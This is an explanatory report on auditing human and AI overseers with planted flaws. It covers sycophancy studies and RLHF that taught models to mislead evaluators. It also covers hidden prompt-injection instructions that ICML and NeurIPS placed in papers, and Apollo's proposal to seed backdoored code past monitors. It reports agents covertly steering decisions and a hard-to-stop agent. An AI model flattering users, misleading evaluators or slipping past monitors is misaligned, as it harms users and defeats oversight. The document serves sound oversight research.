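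Experts disagree much more when there is no such test. Recchia and colleagues also had specialists go sentence by sentence through arguments written by language models and mark the flaws. The subjects included surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a formal grammar.

| Subject | Sentences at least one reviewer faulted | Sentences both reviewers faulted | Share in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
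| Lojban | 1,410 | 1,102 | 22% |
| Surgery | 1,077 | 598 | 44% |

Recchia and colleagues labelled the disputed sentences "ambiguous" instead of choosing a side. An auditor who used a single surgeon's opinion as the answer key could have marked overseers as missing many flaws that another doctor would not have recognised either.

The same difficulty affects research proposals, where a poor choice and a defensible compromise can look alike. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine learning experiments. One proposal in each pair describes a published experiment, and the other is a copy to which a language model has added a single flaw, such as giving a method access to the answers it should predict. The typical edit changes 2% of the text. Automatic checks remove copies that still describe the same experiment or contain wording that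 reveals the change.

To check whether the flaws were real, Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning examine 210 pairs. These validators first chose the sounder proposal in each pair without knowing which was the original. They then saw the intended flaw and decided whether it was real and serious enough to matter. They judged 166 of the 210 flaws valid. The sample had a disproportionate number of difficult pairs, and after correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 86% of all the flaws are valid (95% interval 81% to 91%).

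In most of the disputed cases, the validators agreed that the method had changed but saw the new version as a reasonable alternative, or thought the seriousness of the change depended on details the proposal didn't give. Only one person checked each pair, so the study doesn't show how often two validators would have agreed. The validators also knew that every pair contained an altered proposal. Telling AI judges this made them better at finding the flaw, and it may have helped the validators too.

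Flaws that were hard to detect were also more likely to be invalid. Ebadian and colleagues found that validators accepted 93% of the flaws as valid in pairs where at least two of three leading AI models had chosen the original, but only 66% in pairs where none had. So in about a third of the pairs that all three models got wrong, the planted flaw may not have been a real one.

The medical questions have the same weakness, because selecting questions on which a capable model disagrees with the answer key also selects those on which the key is wrong. OpenAI's contractors likewise kept bugs that a critic had missed, though testers can run a program to see whether it fails. Auditors need to inspect the planted errors that nobody catches most closely, because if 100 reviewers all approve the same one, they may share a blind spot, or the tester may have planted something that was right.

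## Do people approve flawed AI outputs that agree with them?

The Greek teachers and the Python programmers had no reason to hope that the AI's wrong answer was right, but people at work often do. Suppose an analyst asks an AI system to assess her paper on the minimum wage. She may hope the assessment is right because it repeats an opinion she stated in her request, or because it favours her political side, whether or not she mentioned it. She may also hope so because it praises her work, which suits her self-image, or because she can go home if the paper is ready to publish. These reasons don't always coincide, since an assessment that suits her politics may also point out an embarrassing mistake.

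AI systems tend to please their users, which is known as *sycophancy*. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, define it as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They tested five AI assistants of the time and found that accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer, even if the user added "but I'm really not sure". A sycophantic system makes more errors that agree with its user, so an auditor who planted only neutral errors would leave out a kind that is common in ordinary work.

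### Agreement in the ratings that train models

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from a training dataset released by the AI company Anthropic, in which people had chosen the better of two answers. They had GPT-4 label how the answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement was consistently among the best predictors, though people also favoured truthful answers. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

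Agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines the question with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. In three datasets, the answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Raters seem to favor agreement, though some of that preference is probably justified.

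Sharma and colleagues also tested answers that were definitely wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowdworkers chose between a reply that convincingly agreed and one that explained the mistake. They generally preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The wrong replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that an automated model of human preferences scored highest.

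These crowdworkers had not stated the misconception themselves, and they could not look anything up. The experiment therefore shows that a persuasive falsehood can convince people who cannot check it, but it doesn't show that people are easier to fool when they have stated the falsehood themselves.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied flattery of the user's self-image and found that it was common. Eleven models, including GPT-4o, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When members of an online forum had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models still took that person's side 51% of the time.

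They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, though they didn't know this. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table gives the effect of endorsement on scales from 1 to 7.

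| Effect of endorsement (95% interval) | Imagined dispute, 804 people | Imagined dispute, 801 people | Own dispute, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | 0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Belief that they were in the right | 2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | 1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | 1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

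Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the source of those replies more, and were more willing to use it again. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI thought less of the source, but the replies swayed them just as much.

This is good evidence that people reward flattery, but it doesn't isolate how flattery affects their response to a flaw. The endorsing reply was always the one that contradicted the forum's judgement, so agreement with the participant and error varied together. There was also no neutral reply, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as endorsement. Without that comparison, participants may have been penalising criticism as much as rewarding praise. In the live conversations, nobody had established that the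 participant was wrong. Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, as they explain in a 2025 preprint.

### What training on approval does to evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a model trained to win approval gets more of its wrong answers approved. They had people judge the model's outputs before and after such training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

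In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators with experience of reading work had the text and three minutes for each question. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Having people score every output during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic substitutes for human approval. For reading, one model imitated judgements of similar arguments and another imitated general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, a program counted as approved if it passed two simple tests.

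| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but evaluators approved many more of their wrong outputs. Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the first training signal, evaluators did worse than they would have by guessing at random. They put in at least as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the training.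 The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all of the evaluators' tests.

These evaluators had no personal stake in which answer was right, so the training made wrong answers more convincing without making them fit the evaluators' views better. The experiment still matters for oversight because it suggests that natural errors may become harder to catch as developers train models on approval, while an auditor's old planted errors stay as easy to catch as before.

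It is less certain whether ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the texts short during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining part did not contain enough information to answer the question. The automatic judge had no access to the text. Training under these conditions can teach a model to sound right, but it can't teach the model to answer correctly.

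When Chandna and colleagues restored the shortened texts, switched to a newer model and made a few other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model but kept the texts shortened, accuracy hardly improved as the automatic score rose, but it didn't fall, unlike in their rerun of the original set-up. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the test with human evaluators. Wen's team told them it had deliberately limited the judge's information because human evaluators often have limited information too.

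Real people did approve more of the trained models' wrong outputs, so the miss rates hold despite the critique. But the critique does make the experiment poor evidence of how much an ordinary developer's training would raise those rates. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk, but they distinguish paid raters' feedback from users' feedback, and say the latter has already caused trouble in practice. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively sycophantic. OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

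### When the AI shares the user's mistake

Bo and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot agrees with a user's misconceptions during a technical task. Twenty-four undergraduates tried to improve two machine learning programs, each with four planted errors. They used a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions for one program and a chatbot that corrected them for the other. On average, they achieved 4.8% of the possible improvement with the agreeable chatbot and 49.3% with the other. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

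The agreeable chatbot was also designed to give worse answers whenever the student was mistaken. The students may have followed its bad advice because it agreed with them, or because they couldn't tell that it was bad. A third chatbot that was equally wrong but contradicted the student would have helped separate these explanations.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, compared wrong advice that matched a person's own error with advice that didn't. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The closer the AI's estimate was to an expert's earlier mistake, the closer the expert's final estimate was to the AI's. Experts were also more confident when the AI agreed with them.

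But an expert who ignored the AI and repeated her first estimate would also be close to the AI's figure whenever the two had made the same mistake. Having the experts make a second estimate without the AI would have shown how much of the effect was due to its advice.

Rosbach and colleagues also put a time limit on half of the images. Under time pressure, experts relied more on the AI overall, but their reliance was less closely linked to their own earlier mistakes. Hurry therefore seems to make people accept advice in general, not especially advice that confirms what they already thought. This is a good reason to test the effect of wanting to finish quickly separately from the effect of already agreeing with the output.

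People sometimes accept AI outputs that contradict them. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of self-diagnosis with an AI voice assistant, participants became more confident when the assistant confirmed their diagnosis and only slightly less confident when it contradicted them. The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias. Yet participants switched to the assistant's diagnosis in 148 of the 324 cases (46%) in which it contradicted them. Those who switched were then rating their confidence in a different diagnosis, so the small average drop doesn't mean that the contradiction had little effect.

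### Political agreement

Political experiments have produced weaker effects than one might expect from the work on flattery. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans rate their trust in political headlines, check them with a chatbot, and rate them again. One chatbot used left-leaning news sources and reflected left-leaning principles, and the other was its right-leaning equivalent. The 412 participants in the first study each used both chatbots, while the 293 in the second chose one.

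The chatbots failed to give the correct verdict on roughly 9% to 20% of headlines, depending on the chatbot, the study and whether the headline was true. These natural errors changed how much people trusted the headlines. On a five-point scale, trust in a true headline fell by about one point when the chatbot labeled it false. Trust in a false headline rose by 0.45 points in the first study and 0.27 in the second when the chatbot labeled it true.

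How politically close participants felt to the chatbot made little difference, and it had no detectable effect on how much their trust in false headlines changed. The main exception was true headlines that didn't suit their politics. A correct verdict raised trust in these headlines less when participants saw the chatbot as politically distant.

This near-null result deserves weight, but it mostly concerns correct verdicts, because the chatbots were usually right. An auditor would want to know whether a wrong verdict misled people more when it came from their own side. The main analysis did not test this, because it estimated the effects of the verdict and political distance separately. The results on the headlines are also unclear. He and colleagues report that in the second study, trust in false headlines fell less when the headline suited the participant's politics, but the coefficient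 they print indicates the opposite.

An explicit warning about bias may matter more than a list of news sources. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. All held a view that conflicted with the consensus among academic economists, which ChatGPT argued for. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had warned participants that it leaned towards the opposing party, so the warning made people more resistant to arguments that were probably sound. If overseers react the same way, their false alarm rate will be higher for outputs that conflict with their views, whatever happens to their miss rate.

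### From liking an answer to approving an error

The studies of preference apply fairly directly to raters, whose job is to choose the better answer, but much less to reviewers who have to block wrong refunds or faulty code. Cheng's participants wanted advice about a quarrel and weren't asked to find errors. Their quality ratings can reflect warmth and tact as well as accuracy. A reviewer might rate a flattering summary highly and still reject it because a percentage is wrong, and we can't tell from an extra half-point for quality how often this would happen.

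People can also prefer one chatbot without relying on it more. In the second study by He and colleagues, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one, yet in the first study, how close a chatbot's politics were to people's own hardly affected how far they followed its verdicts. Bo's students showed the reverse pattern, rating two chatbots as equally helpful although one of them ruined their work. Asking reviewers which AI system they prefer would therefore be a poor way to predict which system's errors they let through.

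People told to check a model's answers can still accept wrong ones, though. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that a language model was right most of the time but not always, and had each of them question it about four difficult problems. Participants got 71% of the answers right, but would have got 75% right by adopting the model's original answer every time. Reading arguments for both possible answers beforehand made participants less inclined to follow the model. An exploratory analysis found that this helped them when the model was wrong, but overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The study measured deference to the model and did not vary whether the model's answer suited the participant.

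A direct test would give evaluators AI outputs containing the same known error, randomly vary whether the conclusion suits the evaluator, and tell evaluators to look for errors of that kind. It would also need outputs without the error as controls, as in the two-by-two design. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind on opinions, political identity or self-image. The closest is the referee experiment with the antibiotics manuscript, which did not involve AI or measure what the referees believed.

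Wanting to finish quickly is the exception. Beck and colleagues found that, given the same errors, people accepted more of them when they had to type a correction for each figure they rejected.

| What the output suits | A matched pair with the same error | Closest experiment on AI | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated opinion | A summary that confirms or contradicts what the evaluator said beforehand | Rosbach and colleagues | Whether experts would have repeated their mistake without the AI |
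| Political identity | A summary whose conclusion favours the left or the right | He and colleagues | Whether errors from one's own side mislead more |
| Self-image | An assessment that praises or criticises the evaluator's own work | Cheng and colleagues | Whether people would forgive the same flaw in a critical reply |
| Finishing quickly | A wrong figure that is easy or laborious to reject | Beck and colleagues | How large the effect is in a real job |

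An easier version could reuse the misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues collected. Researchers would ask people which misconceptions they believe, then have believers and non-believers check the same wrong answers for factual errors, so they wouldn't need to write two versions. But believers may know less about the subject, and would then miss more errors even if agreement had no effect. The test would therefore also need factual errors on the same subjects that neither group has reason to favor, to measure how well each group spots errors in general.

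## Planted tests of overseers in real use, and proposals for more

There appears to be no published test in which an organisation planted flawed AI outputs among the real ones its staff approve. The nearest tests in real use come from academic conferences. In 2026 the organisers of ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, hid an instruction in every submitted paper to catch referees who used a language model after promising not to.

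### Two random phrases in every paper

ICML received 24,661 papers that year and had about 17,900 reviewers. Most worked under one of two rules. The stricter rule banned language models altogether. The looser one let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Nobody who asked for the looser rule got the stricter one.

The organisers describe the test in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a model and submitted the model's review, it usually contained both phrases.

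The organisers found and deleted 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. They removed 51 of these reviewers from the pool for using a model in more than half of their reviews. ICML requires some authors to review in return for having their own papers considered. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing under this requirement, and the organisers rejected the 497 papers these reviewers represented, about 2% of all submissions.

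With penalties like these, the organisers needed to be sure they weren't accusing innocent people. Software that detects AI-written text from its style can't offer that assurance, because it might accuse someone whose natural style resembles a model's again and again. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, developed the method that ICML adapted, which makes no assumptions about how people write. If a human-written review happens to contain *k* of the *N* phrases on a list, the chance that a randomly drawn phrase is one of them is *k* ÷ *N*, however unusual the reviewer's style. For a whole conference,

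chance of at least one false accusation ≤ *M* ÷ *N*

where *M* is the total of these *k*s over all the reviews. One of the lists that Rao and colleagues tested contained 109,989 invented citations, each with a random surname and year. If 10,000 human-written reviews happened to include 110 of them in total, the chance of wrongly accusing anyone would be at most 0.1%. If *M* is too high for the limit the organisers have set, they exclude some reviews or phrases before checking which phrase belonged to which paper.

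Requiring two phrases makes a coincidence even less likely. A review that contained ten of ICML's 170,000 phrases by chance would include both phrases assigned to its paper about once in 300 million times. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one false accusation at one in 10,000. Someone also read each flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only reporting it. *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews* reports no false accusations when the method's developers tried it on about 38,000 human-written reviews from an earlier conference series.

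### What the count leaves out

The 795 reviews are a lower bound on how many broke the ban. The test detects a violation only if the model follows the hidden instruction and the phrases survive in the submitted review. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. If the rate in real use was 80%, about 1,000 reviews broke the ban, even if the phrases survived in every review where the model included them. The method was also public knowledge for nearly all of the review period, and the organisers think it may have caught only the most careless offenders.

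They describe the 795 as about 1% of all reviews. But that total includes reviews that couldn't break the ban because they were written under the looser rule, so the share among reviewers who had agreed to the ban must be higher.

An anonymous survey after the reviewing suggests that the test missed some rule-breakers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5% of respondents who had reviewed under the ban admitted using a language model. The organisers caught 506 people, between about 4% and 19% of those under the ban, depending on how many of the reviewers willing to accept either rule ended up under it. This range assumes that everyone who preferred the ban got it. The survey drew only 1,486 responses, some from senior organisers, and rule-breakers may have been less willing to answer. Some respondents may also have used a model only to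 polish a few sentences, which a hidden instruction in the paper wouldn't detect.

The test shows that some reviewers submitted machine-written text after agreeing not to. It doesn't show that they judged the papers badly, and the organisers explicitly make no claim about the quality of the reviews. A reviewer they caught might have read the paper closely and used a model to write up her opinion. Someone who followed the rule might still have missed every error. The organisers planted no errors in the papers, so the test can't measure how often reviewers miss them.

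A hidden phrase could still reveal that a reviewer is relying on a chatbot, which a miss rate can't. If a reviewer at the insurance company pastes every letter into a chatbot and copies its verdict, her miss rate is the chatbot's. That rate could be low, but the company no longer has the human check it is paying for. The phrase could reveal this even if she never approved a wrong refund.

Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to the two rules. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under one rule and 26.5% under the other, and average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the looser rule were about 5% to 7% longer. This doesn't show that machine-written reviews are as good as human ones, because the experiment compared rules that many people broke. It also included no papers with known flaws, so two groups could give the same average score even if one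 found far more errors.

An earlier experiment at a major machine learning conference included a planted flaw. According to Kim and colleagues, only one of 79 human reviews identified it, though a single result like this may reflect how hard the flaw was to find as much as the reviewers themselves.

### A mistaken rejection at NeurIPS

Another large machine learning conference, NeurIPS, banned reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because uploading them breaches confidentiality, and used hidden instructions in 2026 to enforce the ban. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, told The Transmitter for *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) that he found hidden text in the first of eight papers he was reviewing for the conference. He assumed that its authors had put it there to manipulate AI reviewers, and rejected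 the paper. He withdrew the rejection after finding similar text in a second paper and reading other researchers' discussion of it online.

His mistake was understandable, since some authors do what he suspected. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that prompts meant for AI reviewers have appeared in published papers. Auer thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason without learning of their mistake. The organising committee told The Transmitter that it asks reviewers who contact it about the hidden text not to penalise the paper, but reviewers who don't ask won't get that reply. Here the reviewer penalised an author because he noticed the planted text. An audit of AI overseers could have a similar effect if someone reported a planted fault and a colleague disabled a working system because of it.

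NeurIPS may also have less protection against false accusations than ICML. The phrases that The Transmitter quotes include "The claims of the paper", which plenty of people write without AI help. Phrases like this are good evidence only if the organisers drew them at random from a long list. If every paper had the same phrases, a reviewer who habitually used them would look guilty each time. The committee won't discuss the details because that would make the method less effective.

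Auer objected mainly that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey who found the same hidden prompt in all four papers she reviewed, called it a "poor mechanism" that doesn't address the larger problems of peer review. She thinks reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the most visible point of failure.

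Nihar Shah, who helped develop the method and led its use at ICML, replied that it is workable and had exposed hundreds of people breaking the rules. He told The Transmitter that he had "hardly seen such strong support for anything" as the method received from researchers tired of getting reviews copied from a chatbot.

Shah's reply shows that many researchers accept the trap, but it doesn't quite answer Auer. Authors who receive careless reviews have good reason to welcome it, but the honest reviewers whose goodwill Auer worries about may not. Nobody has reported whether reviewers became less willing to serve or less careful after the test. Shah's case is stronger at ICML, where reviewers had chosen or accepted the ban and could have known about the method. Agarwal and colleagues also defend the penalties as protecting trust, because authors had relied on the reviewers' promise.

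### The Information Commissioner's suggestion

Public regulators have so far said little about testing overseers. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has an audit toolkit for organisations that use AI. In that toolkit, *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping exercises", in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI".

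The meaning is unclear. Read literally, this describes a reviewer who disagrees with the AI and is then given misleading information, perhaps a false justification for the AI's decision. That would test whether she sticks to a correct judgement under pressure. But it may instead mean that testers should give the reviewer misleading outputs to see whether she disagrees, which would be an ordinary planted-item test. The same person could fail one test and pass the other, since someone who rarely spots errors may still stubbornly defend her judgement when she does spot one.

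The toolkit adds that the exercise "ensures" that the reviewer's input is meaningful. A test can show that it isn't, but someone still has to act on the result.

The suggestion is also optional, since the toolkit lists mystery shopping under "options to consider" rather than "ways to meet our expectations". The ICO's expectations include manageable caseloads, proper training and a log of when and why reviewers override the AI. An organisation could meet all of these and still not know its reviewers' miss rate, because a log of overrides has the same weakness as an approval rate. The toolkit puts the idea under a heading about preventing reviewers from introducing errors into the AI system's future decisions, but planted cases could themselves introduce such errors if someone forgot to remove them from the records.

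In a draft impact assessment for new guidance on automated decisions, the regulator notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently (ICO, 2026).

### Seeded flaws inside AI companies

The most detailed proposal came in November 2026 from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems for safety. The report, by Pistillo and colleagues and already cited on laboratory tests, is about AI agents that do research and engineering inside the companies that develop them. AI monitors check most of this work, and people see very little of it. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week. Automated filtering and summaries reduce these to about 50 that a person reads, or roughly one in every one to two million of all transcripts.

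Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies seed deliberate flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, across all of their agents' activity. The companies would report the share of these flaws that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. A US government standards centre would write the reporting standard.

Companies already test their monitors in this way. Apollo has planted failures of varying severity in records of real agents' work to measure what monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. But Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the human reviewers who come after the monitors. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

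The proposed measure needs a more precise definition of a miss. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws, monitors flag 80, automated filters send 40 of those to a person, and people recognise 30.

| What counts as a miss | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor flagged the flaw, and no person found it | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| No person recognised the flaw | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| A person examined the flaw but did not recognise it | 10 of 40 | 25% |

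Pistillo and colleagues describe the measure as the share of flaws that neither monitors nor people identify, which fits the first row. A flaw then counts as caught if a monitor flags it, even if nobody reads the flag. Their stated aim is to learn how reliably the whole process catches problems, which fits the second row better. Neither rate isolates the performance of the human reviewers, the layer that Pistillo and colleagues most want to examine. If the company installed better monitors, both rates could improve even while its staff became less attentive.

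The definitions could give very different results in practice. If Anthropic's filters chose 50 of the 100,000 flags at random, a flagged flaw would have a one in 2,000 chance of reaching a person, so how carefully that person read would hardly matter. The filters presumably do much better than that, and reporting results for each stage would show whether they do.

An overseer may also catch a flaw too late to prevent harm. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the agent then took two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring such delays separately. Seeded flaws could provide the data, since the tester knows when each one entered the system.

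### Flawed proposals for senior staff

Apollo's other measure covers decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to start a large training run or deploy a model internally. AI agents may prepare the options and recommend one. The company would plant deliberately flawed proposals and report the share that the people in charge override.

Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. This suggests that agents can steer decisions that formally belong to people. But the option an agent favours may also be the best one, so the 86% figure isn't a miss rate.

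The company would also have to report how often managers reject sound proposals, in case they distrust everything an AI suggests. Large training runs are rare, so the company could plant only a few fake proposals. If managers overrode all of ten seeded proposals, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. A fake proposal for something so important would also be hard to keep secret from people who know the company's plans.

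Matched pairs would suit this setting, though Apollo does not propose them. Companies in a race have reason to hope that a new model is safe to deploy, so a tester could put the same statistical mistake in two safety analyses, one recommending deployment and the other a delay, and compare how often managers notice it in each. This would probably have to be a declared exercise with managers from several companies, since no single company makes enough of these decisions.

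### Following natural errors instead

Seeded flaws may be easier for AI monitors to catch than the flaws that AI agents produce. Monitors and agents often learn from similar data, so a mistake that looks right to one may look right to the other. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio to measure this:

ratio = miss rate on the AI system's own flaws ÷ miss rate on independently seeded flaws

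A ratio of 1 indicates that the checker's mistakes are independent of the system's. If a system makes an error in 2% of its outputs and the checker misses 10% of seeded flaws, then at a ratio of 1, 0.2% of outputs should contain an error that the checker misses. At a ratio of 3, the figure is 0.6%.

The real and artificial bugs in Mahmud's hardware designs give a ratio of about 3.1. This ratio measures the blind spots that the AI reviewers shared with the model that wrote the code only if the artificial bugs were otherwise as hard to find as the real ones. The artificial bugs may have been easier for anyone to find.

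To calculate the share of natural errors that overseers catch, somebody has to find those errors. In a 2025 competition held by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities (86%) that the competition had planted in real software. They also found 18 previously unknown natural flaws, but nobody knows what percentage of the natural flaws that was.

A company could instead wait until errors are found and check whether a reviewer had approved the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for AI companies. A company would randomly sample AI-generated work, such as code changes and data analyses, and record what kind of human review each item had received. It would then track which items turned out to be defective, how serious the defects were, and when someone discovered them.

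This method uses real errors, doesn't deceive reviewers, and adds nothing to the queue, so it doesn't change the error rate that reviewers experience. But the company learns only about errors that somebody eventually finds. If reviewers catch 30 defects and another 10 turn up later, the miss rate is at least 25%. If those 10 are only half of the defects that escaped review, the true miss rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. Recent work will also look better than it is, because its defects have had less time to surface.

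Comparisons between kinds of review can also be misleading, because companies are likely to review their riskiest code most carefully. Thoroughly reviewed code could therefore contain more defects than code that someone merely glanced at. A company could avoid this problem by choosing at random which items get the thorough review.

Chan and colleagues expect this to take more effort than any of their other measures of oversight. The company must record which parts of each item an AI wrote, and people have to agree on what counts as a defect. Agreeing is fairly easy for code, but experts can disagree for years about a scientific analysis.

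They also propose controlled tests, in which an AI system is told to try to sabotage research and the company measures how often its oversight catches the attempt. These tests measure whether the company *can* catch a problem, while tracking defects found later shows how much oversight its ordinary work receives. A company that did both could compare the planted flaws its reviewers missed with the natural ones found later, and use the comparison to improve the flaws it plants.

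Publishing the results may be harder than collecting them. Chan and colleagues rate the defect figures as moderately to highly sensitive, because they could expose weak oversight and raise safety concerns. They suggest companies might share sensitive measures only with outside auditors or government officials. This restriction would make it easier for a company to admit a bad result, but other organisations would learn little about how to test their own reviewers.

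## Deception, consent and harm in covert tests

A company that secretly plants flaws among its AI agents' work, as Apollo Research proposes, has to deceive its own reviewers, while outsiders who run covert tests deceive people who never agreed to work with them. Critics complain that testers study people without their consent, take up their time, risk real damage, and expose individuals to shame or punishment. A precaution against one of these problems may not prevent the others. All four complaints arose when researchers at the University of Minnesota sent faulty code to the developers of Linux.

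### Faulty patches for Linux

Linux is a free operating system that runs much of the internet. Anyone can propose a change to its core program, the kernel, by emailing a patch. Maintainers, who each look after part of the code, decide whether to accept it. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu tested whether an attacker could get flaws past them. Using false names, including "James Bond", they sent small patches that each fixed a minor bug but were meant to create a new weakness.

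Wu and Lu (2020) listed their safeguards in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*. They kept each faulty patch under five lines to save time, and used a random email account to make the maintainers harder to trace. As soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, Wu and Lu would point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch, and supply a correct one. They admitted that they had still wasted people's time.

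The University of Minnesota researchers did not ask the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout", as they explained in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021). At first they also did not consult the university's institutional review board (IRB), which rules on the ethics of research with human subjects, because they thought they were studying a process and not people. By the time they did, IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, had accepted their paper and the abstract had caused an outcry on Twitter. The board ruled that the study was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper, although Linderud, Torres-Arias and colleagues had asked it to reconsider. The conference later concluded that the researchers had given the board too little detail (IEEE S&P, 2021).

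In April 2021 the same group sent some poor-quality patches in good faith for a different project, but many developers assumed that the group was tricking them again. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, told colleagues to reject everything from the university. Its computer science department suspended the research the next day. Within a week Wu and Lu (2021) had withdrawn the paper, saying that they did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or see others copy its method.

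The maintainers then had to check whether the group's earlier work was safe. More than 80 developers re-reviewed 435 contributions, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. The faulty patches had taken little time to read. Most of the work arose because the maintainers no longer trusted the group, and it came to 145 re-reviewed contributions for each faulty patch.

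The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board found that maintainers had rejected all three faulty patches themselves. Wu and Lu had given the impression that maintainers approved the patches and that the researchers then stopped them. Maintainers had accepted a fourth patch, which was correct. The researchers believed it was faulty because they had misunderstood the code. The university confirmed the board's findings in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

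The advisory board concluded that the review process had "worked as intended". Catching three planted bugs out of three is weak evidence for that, because a miss rate as high as 63% is compatible with the same result. The conference also noted that maintainers had not necessarily rejected the patches because of the bugs. In the clean-up, 39 of the group's 435 contributions still needed fixing, and developers had already fixed or removed another 25 after accepting them. Maintainers had therefore let through more than 60 of the group's unintentional errors, even though they stopped the planted ones.

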